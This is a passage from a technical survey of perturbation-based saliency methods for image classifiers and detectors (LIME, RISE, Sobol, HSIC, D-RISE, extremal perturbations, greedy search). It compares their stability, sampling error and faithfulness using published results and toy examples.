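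Telnoff and colleagues attribute the good results to regions that follow the document's structure, but the number of regions seems to explain stability better. The 4 × 4 grid ignores the document's content and still gave the most repeatable results, while adding a fine grid to the text boxes made them less stable than SLIC. The paper's plot also shows agreement falling as the number of regions grows. However, the text boxes have the best insertion and deletion scores, which suggests that their positions matter too. The highest R² for any segmentation in the study was 0.571, so even the best additive formula left over 40% of the variation unexplained.

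The most serious consequence was that SLIC could hide a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. Many of the documents carry an identification code specific to their type, and earlier studies had found that classifiers become much less accurate when the codes are obscured. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents and found 15 in which LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39, so an analyst who looked at the usual top five would have missed it. But the researchers chose the 15 documents because the text boxes had found the code, so the comparison could not reveal codes that only SLIC would have found.

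Large pretrained segmentation models can outline whole objects. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) used one of these, Segment Anything, to supply LIME's regions. It compared Segment Anything with four older algorithms on 100 ImageNet photographs, adjusting each to produce a similar number of regions, about 21 on average. Removing the highlighted regions changed the network's prediction in 72 photographs with Segment Anything and in 33 to 44 with the older algorithms. Keeping only the highlighted regions preserved the prediction in 77 photographs with Segment Anything and in 79 with the best of the older algorithms. The highlighted regions were somewhat larger with Segment Anything, which may account for part of its advantage when they were removed.

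Knab and colleagues also asked 87 people to rate the explanations for 20 of the photographs from 1 to 5. Explanations that used Segment Anything averaged 4.16, and those that used the next best algorithm averaged 3.25. The participants judged how well the explanations matched their intuition, so the ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. People prefer a map that outlines a whole dog to one that marks fragments of it, whichever the network relied on. The procedure could also hide small shortcuts. It discards regions smaller than 500 pixels, roughly a 22-by-22 square, and assigns their pixels to a neighbouring region, so a small code or watermark could never get its own coefficient.

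### Variation between runs

Even with fixed regions, the random masks make the result vary. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) was an early warning that fitting LIME involves several sources of uncertainty which users tend to overlook. Garreau and Mardaoui's theorem gives a number of masks that is enough to bring the coefficients within a distance ε of their limits. It grows in proportion to

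d⁷ · e^(4/ν²) / ε²

apart from a logarithmic term and constants. Doubling the number of superpixels multiplies it by 128, and at the default width the exponential alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. A bound this loose has no practical use for choosing a sample size, and LIME does far better in practice.

Lindl and colleagues ran LIME ten times on each of 100 ImageNet photographs with the default settings, keeping the superpixels fixed. They compared the rankings of the ten superpixels with the largest average coefficients. Agreement averaged 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to a rank correlation of about 0.88. It was lower, at 0.852 and 0.723, with two versions that fill the gaps with generated content. The default result is much higher than the 0.432 that Telnoff and colleagues found for quickshift, but their measure covers every region, including the many with coefficients near zero, whose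 order is mostly chance. The top of a LIME ranking on a photograph is probably fairly repeatable, and the rest much less so.

Knab and colleagues describe four methods meant to reduce the variation by changing how LIME samples or fits. S-LIME estimates how many masks a stable result needs, and BayLIME adds prior knowledge to the regression. GLIME draws masks from a different distribution. SLICE removes superpixels with spurious effects and adapts the perturbation. More reliable sampling brings the coefficients closer to their limits, but those limits still depend on the regions and the fill.

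Knab and colleagues compared standard LIME with S-LIME, GLIME and BayLIME by repeating each explanation 16 times and measuring the average standard deviation of the coefficients. For every segmentation, the four versions were within 0.001 of one another. Using Segment Anything to define the regions also made little difference, giving 0.010 compared with 0.011 to 0.012 for older segmentation algorithms. This would be expected if stability depends mainly on the number of regions. However, the test was not very fair to the three variants. It fixed the number of masks at 256, although S-LIME is designed to choose that number, and it ran BayLIME without any prior knowledge. With only 21 regions per photograph, there was also less variation for any of them to remove.

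## Averaging over random masks: RISE and its successors

LIME's coefficients depend on how a separate algorithm segments the image. RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) needs neither a segmentation nor a regression. Like LIME, it runs the network on thousands of randomly masked copies of the image, but it draws the masks on a coarse grid and averages the results. Petsiuk and colleagues define a pixel's importance as the expected class score when that pixel is visible and the rest of the image is masked at random.

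### From the definition to a weighted average

For an image x, a random mask M and a class score f, the importance of pixel λ is

S(λ) = E[ f(x ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

The condition M(λ) = 1 restricts the average to masks that keep the pixel. As a sum over individual masks m, this becomes

S(λ) = Σ_m f(x ⊙ m) · P(M = m | M(λ) = 1)

A mask that removes λ has a conditional probability of zero. A mask that keeps λ has a conditional probability of P(M = m) / p, where p is the chance that a random mask keeps the pixel. Since m(λ) is either 0 or 1, a single expression covers both cases:

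S(λ) = (1/p) · Σ_m f(x ⊙ m) · m(λ) · P(M = m)

There are far too many masks for the full sum, so RISE draws N of them at random and uses

S(λ) ≈ (1 / pN) · Σ_i f(x ⊙ M_i) · M_i(λ)

The analyst multiplies each mask by the score of the copy it produced, adds up the results and divides by pN. No mask depends on the result of another, so the classifier can score all the copies at the same time, which Sarpong and Commey list among the method's advantages.

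In the photograph in which ResNet50 apparently mistook a black sheep for a cow, masked copies that show the black sheep have higher "cow" scores on average. Their masks therefore get more weight in the sum, and the black sheep gets a higher total than the white ones. Each forward pass returns a score for every class, so the same copies also supply the "sheep" map without further forward passes. Petsiuk and colleagues show a similar case with two birds, where ResNet50 gave "bird" 100% and "person" 39%. The map for "person" marks mostly the bird on the left.

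The number f can also come from a model other than a classifier. For a captioning network, Petsiuk and colleagues used the probability of the next word, given the image and the words so far. This gave separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in one caption.

### Where zero lies

Take the three-region classifier again, keep each region with probability 0.5, and add a region D that has no effect on the score:

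| Region | Mean score when kept (RISE) | Mean score when removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (one eye) | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| B (other eye) | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| D (no effect) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |

Unlike occlusion, RISE ranks the eyes first. But D gets 0.65, even though the classifier ignores it, because 0.65 is the mean score of all the masked copies. A region is irrelevant in RISE when its value equals that mean, which differs from image to image. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) shows one traffic-sign map with values from 0.016 to 0.023 and another with values from 0.375 to 0.550, so no single threshold could separate important pixels from unimportant ones in both.

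Their remedy is to report the last column of the table, the mean score when the mask keeps the pixel minus the mean score when it removes it. Only the weight in the sum changes:

S′(λ) ≈ (1/N) · Σ_i f(x ⊙ M_i) · (M_i(λ) − p) / (p(1 − p))

Irrelevant pixels now come out near zero, and pixels that lower the score come out negative. In a photograph labelled "suit", for instance, the area around the necktie was negative. The new map is easier to read but contains no new information. Subtracting the mean score of all the copies from S and then dividing by 1 − p gives S′, so both maps put the pixels in the same order. They therefore get the same result on any test that uses only the order, as the deletion and insertion scores do.

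The differences of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.10 are also the coefficients LIME's regression gives when all masks are weighted equally. So at a keep-probability of 0.5, RISE estimates much the same quantity as LIME with a wide kernel. The two methods differ mainly in the shape of the regions and in what fills them when they are masked.

The result depends on the keep-probability p. The difference for an eye is 0.8 · (1 − p), because the eye matters only when the other one is masked, while the difference for the background is always 0.1. At p = 0.9 the eye gets 0.08, so the background ranks first again. RISE with nearly everything visible is close to occlusion and has the same problem with redundant evidence. At p = 0.1 the eye gets 0.72, but a real network would have to classify photographs that are nine tenths black.

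### How the masks are made

For a 224-pixel image, Petsiuk and colleagues build each mask as follows:

1. Draw a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, with equal chances of each.
2. Enlarge it to 256 by 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells smoothly. Each cell becomes 32 pixels wide.
3. Cut out a 224 by 224 window, shifted by a random distance of up to 32 pixels in each direction.

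Multiplying the image by the mask turns the removed parts black and dims the transitions. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for the network VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, numbers they chose by trial.

RISE gives two reasons for not masking each pixel independently. Slight changes to scattered pixels can greatly alter a network's score, as they do in adversarial images, which are made to fool networks. Independent masking would also need more samples, because there would be 2^50,176 possible masks instead of 2^49 grids. A further problem is that independent masks would almost never hide a whole part of an object. With half the pixels missing at random, about half of each part stays visible in every copy, so the scores show little about which part mattered.

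Interpolation avoids hard edges that the network might respond to and makes the map smooth. The random shift keeps the cell borders from falling in the same place every time. Neither makes the map much finer than a cell, so RISE can't separate two details a few pixels apart. Interpolation also makes the formula slightly inexact. As Covert and colleagues note, RISE gives the mean score with a pixel included only if one ignores the enlarging step, because an enlarged mask can partly keep a pixel.

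*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) notes that the user must choose the number of masks, the share of cells left visible and the density of the grid. Different choices give visibly different maps of the same image, and the best choice may depend on the kind of image.

### Sampling error and background noise

How far a RISE map is from its limit follows from ordinary sampling theory. Suppose that among the masks that keep a certain pixel, the class score has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Treating the masks as strictly zeros and ones, the standard error of the pixel's value is

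√[ (σ² + (1 − p) · μ²) / (pN) ]

With μ = 0.5, σ = 0.3 and p = 0.5, the error is about 0.021 for 1,000 masks and 0.007 for 8,000. Halving the error takes four times as many forward passes.

The second term under the root arises because RISE divides by pN, the expected number of masks that keep the pixel, while the actual number varies. Out of 1,000 masks, a pixel might survive in 516 or in 484, and its value rises or falls accordingly, regardless of the pixel's importance. The map would be blotchy even if the network gave every masked copy the same score. Dividing by the actual count instead removes this term and leaves σ / √(pN), or 0.013 for 1,000 masks and 0.005 for 8,000. This correction needs no extra masks, and at these values it improves accuracy as much as using more than twice as many.

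An error of 0.007 is small on a map that runs from 0.375 to 0.550, but errors matter more when the range is narrower. On a map that runs from 0.016 to 0.023, even if the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.1, the error after 8,000 masks with the better division would be about 0.0016, nearly a quarter of the range.

Petsiuk and colleagues show failure cases in which RISE found the important features but left noise across the background, which they attribute partly to the limited number of masks. They say the noise is a particular problem when objects vary in size. One likely reason is that the grid has only one cell size. Suppose an object adds 0.8 to the score. If it fits into one cell, that cell's value is 0.4 above the background. If the evidence is spread evenly over 16 cells, each cell's value is only 0.025 above the background, which is about the standard error for 1,000 masks.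 A coarser grid would help with the large object but would blur the small one.

Other groups have measured how repeatable the maps are. *GeoXplain* (2026), which applies RISE to weather-forecasting networks, compared maps made with independent sets of masks. In a small test on nine case variants, their average correlation was about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with up to 32,768 masks per run, and counted only 389 of the maps as converged. The count depends on how strictly one defines convergence, and maps with a narrow range are bound to do badly. Still, the maximum was four times the number of masks that Petsiuk and colleagues used for ResNet50. Their benchmark results hardly changed between three runs, but those are averages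 over thousands of images, which can be stable even when individual maps vary.

The noise also matters when RISE is used to judge other methods. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used RISE, with 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid, as a control for explanation methods that use a network's internals. When such a method outperforms RISE, the paper attributes the difference to the method's fit to the network's architecture, but noise in the RISE map could also produce that difference.

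### Sampling where the map is already bright

RISE places as many masks over empty sky as over the object. *Iterative and Adaptive Sampling with Spatial Attention for Black-Box Model Explanations* (Vasu and Long, 2019) proposes IASSA, which concentrates masks on promising areas. IASSA starts with a rough map from a sliding window 45 pixels wide. It then keeps the area where the map exceeds 0.3, samples new masks there, computes a new map and repeats, optionally shrinking the window as it goes. A round takes about 0.8 seconds with ResNet-50, and the user can stop at any time.

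Between rounds, IASSA adjusts the map with a second one, which Vasu and Long call an attention map. They compute it from the internal features of a separate network trained on ImageNet, by measuring how similar each location's features are to those of every other location. The aim is to draw the result towards the outlines of whole objects. (As printed, their formula would subtract the attention term at the setting they used, which is presumably a slip.)

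On MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, IASSA's brightest pixel fell on the object in 42% of cases, compared with 25% for RISE. The two methods were almost equal on deletion, at 0.188 for IASSA and 0.185 for RISE, and both scored 1.0 on insertion. IASSA's gain was therefore in agreement with human outlines, and it may have come from the second network. A map that takes its outlines from another network could mark a whole snowboard when the classifier relied on only one end of it. In one of Vasu and Long's results, every measure except deletion kept improving with further rounds, which they took as a sign that the classifier's influence on the map was weakening.

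Most image-level measures peaked around the fifteenth round and then declined, which Vasu and Long attribute to oversampling. Some maps also contained stripes because the window's width and stride were mismatched. A more basic risk of any adaptive scheme is that an early mistake is hard to undo, since an area that looks unimportant in the rough first map may get few or no further masks.

### Masks in five colours

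A black mask removes colour and shape together. Hatakeyama and colleagues tried to separate them with MC-RISE, which paints each masked cell one of five colours at random: red, green, blue, white or black. It produces one map per colour, showing the mean score when a pixel is painted that colour minus the mean score when it is left unpainted. A negative value means painting the pixel that colour lowers the score.

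If all five colours lower the score, the network probably relied on the shape or texture underneath. If only some do, the original colour mattered. On a traffic sign with a white arrow, covering the arrow with any of the colours lowered the score. The network had misclassified another sign, "priority road", as "no vehicles", and painting its centre red strongly raised the score for the right answer. Hatakeyama and colleagues suspected that overexposure had bleached the colour from the photograph. On ImageNet photographs, the five maps often looked alike, which suggests that colour mattered less than texture.

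The extra detail makes the maps noisier. With 8,000 masks and half the cells masked, only about 800 masks paint a given pixel a particular colour, while 4,000 leave it visible. The maps can show sensitivity only to the five colours in the set.

### Sobol indices

RISE compares average scores. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, instead measure how much of the variation in the score each region accounts for. Sobol indices come from the study of physical and economic models, where they show which inputs an output is most sensitive to. Let X_i be the random mask value of cell i, and let X_∼i be the values of all the other cells. The two main indices are

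first-order: S_i = Var( E[f | X_i] ) / Var(f)

total: T_i = E[ Var(f | X_∼i) ] / Var(f)

The first-order index is the share of the variance that cell i explains alone. The total index is the share that remains, on average, when every other cell is fixed and only cell i varies, so it includes everything that i does in combination with others. The gap between them shows how much a cell's effect depends on its context. For the toy classifier, with each region kept or removed at even odds:

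| Region | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| A (one eye) | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| B (other eye) | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| D (no effect) | 0 | 0 |

The first-order indices add up to about two thirds. The remaining third comes from the interaction between the two eyes. The total index counts it once for each eye, so the totals add up to more than 1. The background looks much weaker here than in RISE because variance squares the effects, so an effect a quarter the size of an eye's contributes a sixteenth as much variance. Fel and colleagues compare the first-order index to occlusion, but the comparison is loose because occlusion gives each eye a score of zero.

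To estimate the total index, they compare pairs of masks that differ in a single cell:

1. Draw two sets of N masks, using a quasi-random sequence that covers the possibilities more evenly than chance would. The values lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so a cell can be partly dimmed.
2. For each cell, copy the first set but take that cell's values from the second.
3. Run the network on all of these masked copies.
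4. For each cell, average the squared change in score between the original and altered masks, halve it, and divide by the variance of the scores.

The Sobol method takes N(d + 2) forward passes for a grid of d cells. With an 11 by 11 grid and N = 32, that is 3,936 passes, about half of what RISE uses for ResNet50. Fel and colleagues compared shorter runs with a run of 10,000 passes on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a 7 by 7 grid for both methods. The rank correlation rose from 0.8 after 1,000 passes to 0.97 after 7,000 for Sobol, and from 0.65 to 0.73 for RISE.

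A variance has no sign, so a region that lowers the score looks the same as one that raises it. Fel and colleagues therefore offer a variant that covers each cell once and gives its index the sign of the resulting drop in score. This brings back the weakness of occlusion, so both eyes in the toy classifier get a signed index of zero. Removing the head from Gu and Tresp's zebra photograph slightly raised ResNet's score, so a signed map could mark the head as strong evidence against "zebra".

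### A dependence measure: HSIC

The Sobol estimate is wasteful because a pair of masks that differ in one cell provides no information about the total index of any other cell. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) uses every mask for every cell, as RISE does. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is zero when two random quantities are independent and grows as they become more dependent. A cell is important if the score depends statistically on whether the mask kept it.

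For each cell i, the method fills two N by N tables with one entry for every pair of masked copies. An entry of K_i is high if the two masks treat cell i alike, and an entry of L is high if the two copies have similar scores. The estimate is

HSIC_i = tr(K_i H L H) / (N − 1)²

where tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting table and H subtracts the averages. The result is large when copies that agree on cell i tend to have similar scores and copies that disagree on it tend not to.

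HSIC compares the whole distribution of scores with the cell kept and with the cell removed. Suppose the score is always 0.5 when a cell is removed, but is 0.1 or 0.9 equally often when the cell is kept, depending on another cell. The mean is 0.5 either way, so RISE treats the cell as irrelevant, while HSIC gives it a positive value. HSIC still misses a cell if removing it leaves the whole distribution unchanged. This can happen when the score depends only on whether two cells are in the same state, kept or removed. The total Sobol index would detect such a cell.

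Novello and colleagues used 764 or 1,536 masks on a 7 by 7 grid. For ResNet50, an explanation took 0.96 seconds with the smaller number and 1.67 with the larger, compared with 5.25 for Sobol and 8.43 for RISE. Their maps also converged much sooner than those of the other two methods, measured against a run with 13,000 passes. They draw masks by Latin hypercube sampling, which may help because it keeps each cell in very nearly the same number of masks and so avoids the counting error described above.

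For ResNet50, HSIC had a better deletion score than RISE with either number of masks (0.106 or 0.105 against 0.114), but RISE was clearly ahead on insertion, with 0.554 against HSIC's best of 0.481. Novello and colleagues think this is because RISE's maps are more spread out. A map scores well on deletion if it pinpoints the few most important regions, while insertion builds up an image from nothing, so including secondary evidence in the map improves the score.

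RISE and most of its relatives end with one number per region, which *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* identifies as the remaining weakness of this line of work. HSIC can also score pairs:

HSIC_i×j = HSIC_(i,j) − HSIC_i − HSIC_j

If each cell is equally likely to be masked or kept, and K is chosen suitably, this isolates the part of the dependence that belongs to the pair alone. The same masked copies are used for all 1,176 pairs of cells, so no further passes are needed. In a photograph of a puma, the whiskers on the two sides scored 9.2 as a pair, while the most important single cell, at the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. Novello and colleagues chose their examples for clarity and say that not every image has strong interactions. They take a high value as a sign that two regions matter only when both are disturbed. But two regions that the network needs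 together would get the same value as two that can replace each other.

### Object detectors and other outputs

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a location and a set of class probabilities, and the list changes whenever the image does. There is no fixed number to serve as f. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, solved this with D-RISE, which keeps RISE's masks and replaces the class score with a measure of similarity. For the detection t to be explained and a box j that the detector proposes on a masked copy,

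s(t, j) = overlap(t, j) · cosine(P_t, P_j) · O_j

The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The cosine compares their class probabilities, and O_j is the detector's estimate of how likely box j is to contain any object (this factor is omitted for detectors that give no such estimate). A mask's weight is the highest similarity that any box reaches. If the best match on some copy has an overlap of 0.8, a cosine of 0.9 and an O_j of 0.95, the mask gets a weight of 0.68. Because the factors multiply, a box in the right place with the wrong label gets a low similarity.

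D-RISE, using 5,000 masks on a 16 by 16 grid, took about 70 seconds per image with YOLOv3 and 170 with Faster R-CNN to explain all the detections in the image. A finer 30 by 30 grid gave more speckled maps, as expected from the sampling argument. Novello and colleagues later applied HSIC to a newer version of YOLO, using a similar score, and it took 34 seconds, compared with 155 for D-RISE.

A detector's saliency maps often extend outside the boxes it draws, so they give information that the boxes don't. Averaged over all detected sinks, the maps were bright above the box, where the tap usually is, even though the people who labelled the training images hadn't counted the tap as part of the sink. A map can also be computed for a detection that the detector never made. For a backpack that the detector had missed, the map still marked the straps, which suggests that the detector had found relevant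 features and lost the object at a later stage.

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues also tested D-RISE on a detector trained with a planted shortcut. They trained YOLOv3 on images in which they had drawn a coloured dot at a top corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign. On clean test images, its precision on these two classes fell by a relative 11% and 13%. When they moved the dot in test images, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant where there was none, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. The average map for hydrants also had a bright spot at the corner. This is better evidence than a plausible-looking map, because the researchers knew what the detector had learned to use. But they showed only a handful of images and didn't count how often the map found the dot. In one image, the detector took a hydrant for a bottle, and the paper attributes the error to the dot in the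 caption but to the shape of the hydrant's top in the text.

Other methods change what the masks remove or how the results are combined. Transformer Input Sampling, described in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), adapts RISE to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches called tokens, by sampling tokens instead of pixels. Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, explain why a network places two images, such as a bee and a fly, close together or far apart in its internal space. Instead of taking RISE's weighted sum, they add the masks that bring the images closest together and subtract those that push them furthest apart. Using both groups of masks gave nearly the same pattern as using one, with less noise because twice as many masks contributed.

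## Searching for a small decisive region

RISE and similar methods average the class score over thousands of random masks. An analyst can instead search for a single mask that either keeps a small region sufficient for the network to recognise the object or hides a small region without which recognition fails. The result is one altered image, and anyone with access to the network can check the claim by running that image through it again.

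Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, define two regions to search for. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of an image that allows a confident classification on its own. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification. In their photograph of seals, a small piece showing part of a whiskered face was enough for more than 90% confidence in "seal", but a much larger region had to be removed to prevent a confident classification.

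The three-region classifier shows how the two can differ. Suppose that a score above 0.5 counts as confident:

| Region | Score if the analyst keeps only this | Score if the analyst removes only this |
|---|---|---|
| A (one eye) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B (other eye) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A and C | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Eye A or eye B alone is enough to keep the score, but destroying it requires removing both. Neither the smallest sufficient region nor the smallest destroying region includes the background, which occlusion ranked first. But the sufficient region omits an eye that would have worked equally well, and the destroying region doesn't show that one eye is enough. Dabkowski and Gal look for a region that does well both at keeping the score when shown alone and at destroying it when removed, which for this classifier means both eyes.

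### Meaningful perturbation

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for a small region to delete. They blur the deleted pixels and choose the mask m that minimises

λ₁ · Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ · Σ|∇m|^β + f(image altered by m)

The first term measures the deleted area, the second measures how abruptly the mask changes from pixel to pixel, and f is the class score. The opposite search looks for the smallest region to keep, by minimising λ · Σm − f.

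Fong and Vedaldi find the mask by gradient descent. They compute how the total would respond to a small change in each mask value, then adjust all the values slightly. They repeat this 300 times by default. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so the method is not black-box, despite the paper's title.

Without the smoothness term, the descent tends to find patterns that fool the network instead of regions the network relies on. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added fine swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it left a pole in place and put sharp marks in the sky. Dabkowski and Gal show an almost invisible mask that stops a classifier from recognising a tabby cat. Thousands of tiny changes, each in the most damaging direction, can add up to a large effect, and the area penalty does little to prevent this. The penalty for dimming every pixel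 of a 224-by-224 image by 1% is about the same as the penalty for deleting one 22-by-22 square.

Fong and Vedaldi make such patterns harder to form in several ways. They optimise a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarge it eightfold, so the mask cannot contain fine detail. They set β to 3, which penalises sharp edges heavily. A jump from 0 to 1 between neighbouring pixels adds 1 to the penalty, while the same change spread over ten pixels adds 0.01. They also shift the image by a few pixels at random during the search. A pattern that works only in exact alignment with the image then loses its effect, but a mask over a dog's face still covers the face. Finally, they prefer blur to a constant colour or noise, because blur makes sharp contrasts harder to create.

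To check the results, they simplified the masks into on-off shapes and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using blur, noise and a constant colour in turn. The class score fell quickly with all three, which suggests that the masks had found the regions that mattered and not just patterns that disrupted the classifier.

The starting point also matters. In the toy classifier, the score falls only when xA + xB drops below 1, so dimming both eyes slightly changes nothing. The slope for each eye is therefore zero at the full image, and a descent that began there would never find the eyes. Fong and Vedaldi start from a circle in the centre of the image, just large enough to suppress 99% of the score. This starts the search beyond any such flat region, but it may favour central evidence when evidence elsewhere would do as well.

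One mask for "chocolate sauce" covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi blurred each object separately and confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the classifier. They suggest that the training photographs for this class contain more spoons than jars. They also compared eyes with feet in 3,558 photographs of animals from 76 classes. In every class, the masks deleted the eyes more strongly on average.

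### Fixing the area

The penalty weights have no natural values. Suppose each region deleted from the toy classifier's input adds a penalty of λ. The best choice is then to delete everything if λ is below 0.1, both eyes if it is between 0.1 and 0.4, and nothing if it is higher. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, criticise the earlier method because score, area and smoothness have no common unit, so the meaning of the trade-off is unclear.

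They fix the area instead. For a given share a of the image, they look for the smooth mask of that size that keeps the class score highest:

m_a = argmax f(image altered by m), subject to area(m) = a

They repeat this for several areas and choose the smallest one whose score reaches a threshold. They call the result an extremal perturbation.

To enforce the area, the method sorts all the mask values and compares them with a list containing the numbers of zeros and ones that match the target area, penalising any difference heavily. This also rules out faint patterns spread over the whole image, because nearly every value must be close to 0 or 1. Building each mask from overlapping soft-edged discs guarantees smoothness. The search still needs gradients, and it needs more of them than before, with 1,600 steps for each of six areas from 5% to 80%, or 9,600 per image.

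The threshold now affects which regions are selected. In the toy classifier, the best single region is an eye, with a score of 0.8, and the best pair is an eye and the background, with 0.9. By default, Fong and colleagues require the kept region to match the score of the whole image, which would select the eye and the background. A threshold at 80% of the full score would select only one eye.

The paper interprets the final mask as proof that no smaller mask gives an equally high score. This would be true if the search always found the best mask for each area, but gradient descent can't guarantee that, and the true minimum may lie between two of the six areas. The paper also reports that the score rose consistently with area, up to the smallest sufficient area, in 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. But for an image that needs only 10%, the test includes just one smaller area and nothing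 to compare it with, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Networks that produce masks in one pass

Dabkowski and Gal avoid a separate search for every image by training a second network to produce the masks. During training, they adjust this mask generator to minimise

λ₁ · roughness + λ₂ · area − log f(region kept) + λ₃ · f(region removed)^λ₄

The last two terms reward a region that is enough for the classifier to identify the class and whose removal prevents it from doing so. They trained one generator for each classifier, on 250,000 ImageNet photographs. To stop the generator from exploiting one kind of replacement, they filled the removed areas with a blurred copy of the image half the time and with a random colour plus noise otherwise.

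The generator also takes a class as input. At first it masked the main object whatever the class, so in 30% of cases Dabkowski and Gal supplied a class that was not in the image and rewarded an empty mask.

Training the generator uses the classifier's gradients, but the finished generator runs without the classifier and can process more than a hundred images per second. A search tests its mask on the classifier, whereas the generator uses what it learned from other images to predict which region would be decisive. If the classifier relies on something unusual in one photograph, such as a watermark, the generator may well produce an ordinary mask of the object. Running the classifier on the masked image would reveal a bad prediction and take only two forward passes.

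In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) tested which parts of this approach matter. Their generator takes the classifier's internal activity as input, without a class name. A fairly simple version outperformed many that were more complicated, and combining a reward for the kept region with one for the removed region worked best. Training on only ten images per class raised the error by 0.7 percentage points.

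The error measures disagreement with boxes that people drew around the objects, so a low value doesn't establish faithfulness. When Phang and colleagues continued to train the classifier on masked images alongside the generator, the error fell from 35.7% to 33.4%, but the generator was then learning to satisfy a changing pool of classifiers. They point out that such maps show what could be useful to any classifier and may be inadequate for explaining a specific one. An analyst who wants to know why a particular network made a mistake should therefore prefer the version trained with a fixed classifier, despite its higher error.

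### Greedy search over regions

An analyst without gradients can divide the image into a few dozen regions and search over combinations of them. The search is usually greedy. The analyst tries each region, keeps the one that gives the best result, then tries each remaining region together with it, and so on. The regions are ranked in the order they were selected.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, apply this to regions built from an existing heat map. They cut the image into small patches, sort the patches by their importance in a map from another method such as HSIC, and bundle patches of similar rank. One region can therefore contain patches from opposite sides of the photograph. They rate a set of regions by adding four terms:

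- how certain the network is about the image with only these regions visible
- how much the regions differ from one another
- how closely the features of the visible part match those of the target
- how poorly the features of the remaining part match them

This version needs more than inputs and outputs, since it uses a feature extractor and a network specially trained to report its uncertainty. Later work keeps the last two ideas but replaces the features with the class score. For a set of regions S, the rating is

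F(S) = f(S) + 1 − f(everything except S)

In the toy classifier, F is 0.9 for either eye and 0.3 for the background, so the search starts with an eye. Adding the other eye raises F to 1.7, while adding the background raises it only to 1.1, so the search ranks both eyes above the background. If the search used f(S) alone, it would choose the background second, because adding the other eye doesn't raise f(S) once one eye is included.

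Chen and colleagues claim that greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible rating. The theorem they cite requires a submodular rating, which means that a region never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, show that F can't have this property except in trivial cases. The reason is a symmetry. Adding a region first and adding it last both change F by

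f(region alone) − f(nothing) + f(whole image) − f(whole image without the region)

In a submodular rating, a region's contribution can only shrink or stay the same as the set grows. If each region contributes the same amount whether it is added first or last, its contribution must be constant throughout, so F would have to be a sum with no interactions between regions.

The two-eyed classifier is one of these trivial cases. If there were three eyes and any one were enough, the first eye would add 0.8 to F, the second nothing and the third another 0.8. After the first eye, greedy search would select the background, which adds 0.2, and leave the other two eyes until last.

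The symmetry covers only two of Chen and colleagues' four terms. Their proof, however, assumes that each added region contributes to the interpretation, which is close to what a user would want to find out. The 63% guarantee therefore doesn't explain why greedy search does very well on deletion and insertion scores.

Greedy search also takes many forward passes. With n regions, it rates n candidates, then n − 1, and so on, for a total of n(n + 1)/2. F requires two forward passes per candidate, one for the selected regions and one for the rest, which makes n(n + 1) passes. For 64 regions, that is 4,160, close to the 4,080 per image that *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* reports for ResNet-101. A 14 by 14 grid would take 38,612.

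### PhaseWin

Gu and colleagues reduce the cost by not rating every remaining region at every step. Their method, PhaseWin, works in phases:

1. Rate all the remaining regions and select the best. Its contribution becomes the reference for the phase.
2. Put regions whose contribution is a large enough fraction of the reference into a pool. Discard those with a very small fraction, and leave the others for the next phase.
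3. Take the best regions in the pool, 16 at a time by default for 50 or 64 regions, and rate only the promising ones again. Select a region or postpone it, then refill the window from the pool.
4. End the phase when a new rating falls too far below the reference, and return to step 1.

PhaseWin averaged 908 forward passes, compared with 1,744 for greedy search, on 5,000 photographs that ResNet-101 classified correctly, each divided into about 50 superpixels. PhaseWin's deletion and insertion scores were slightly worse.

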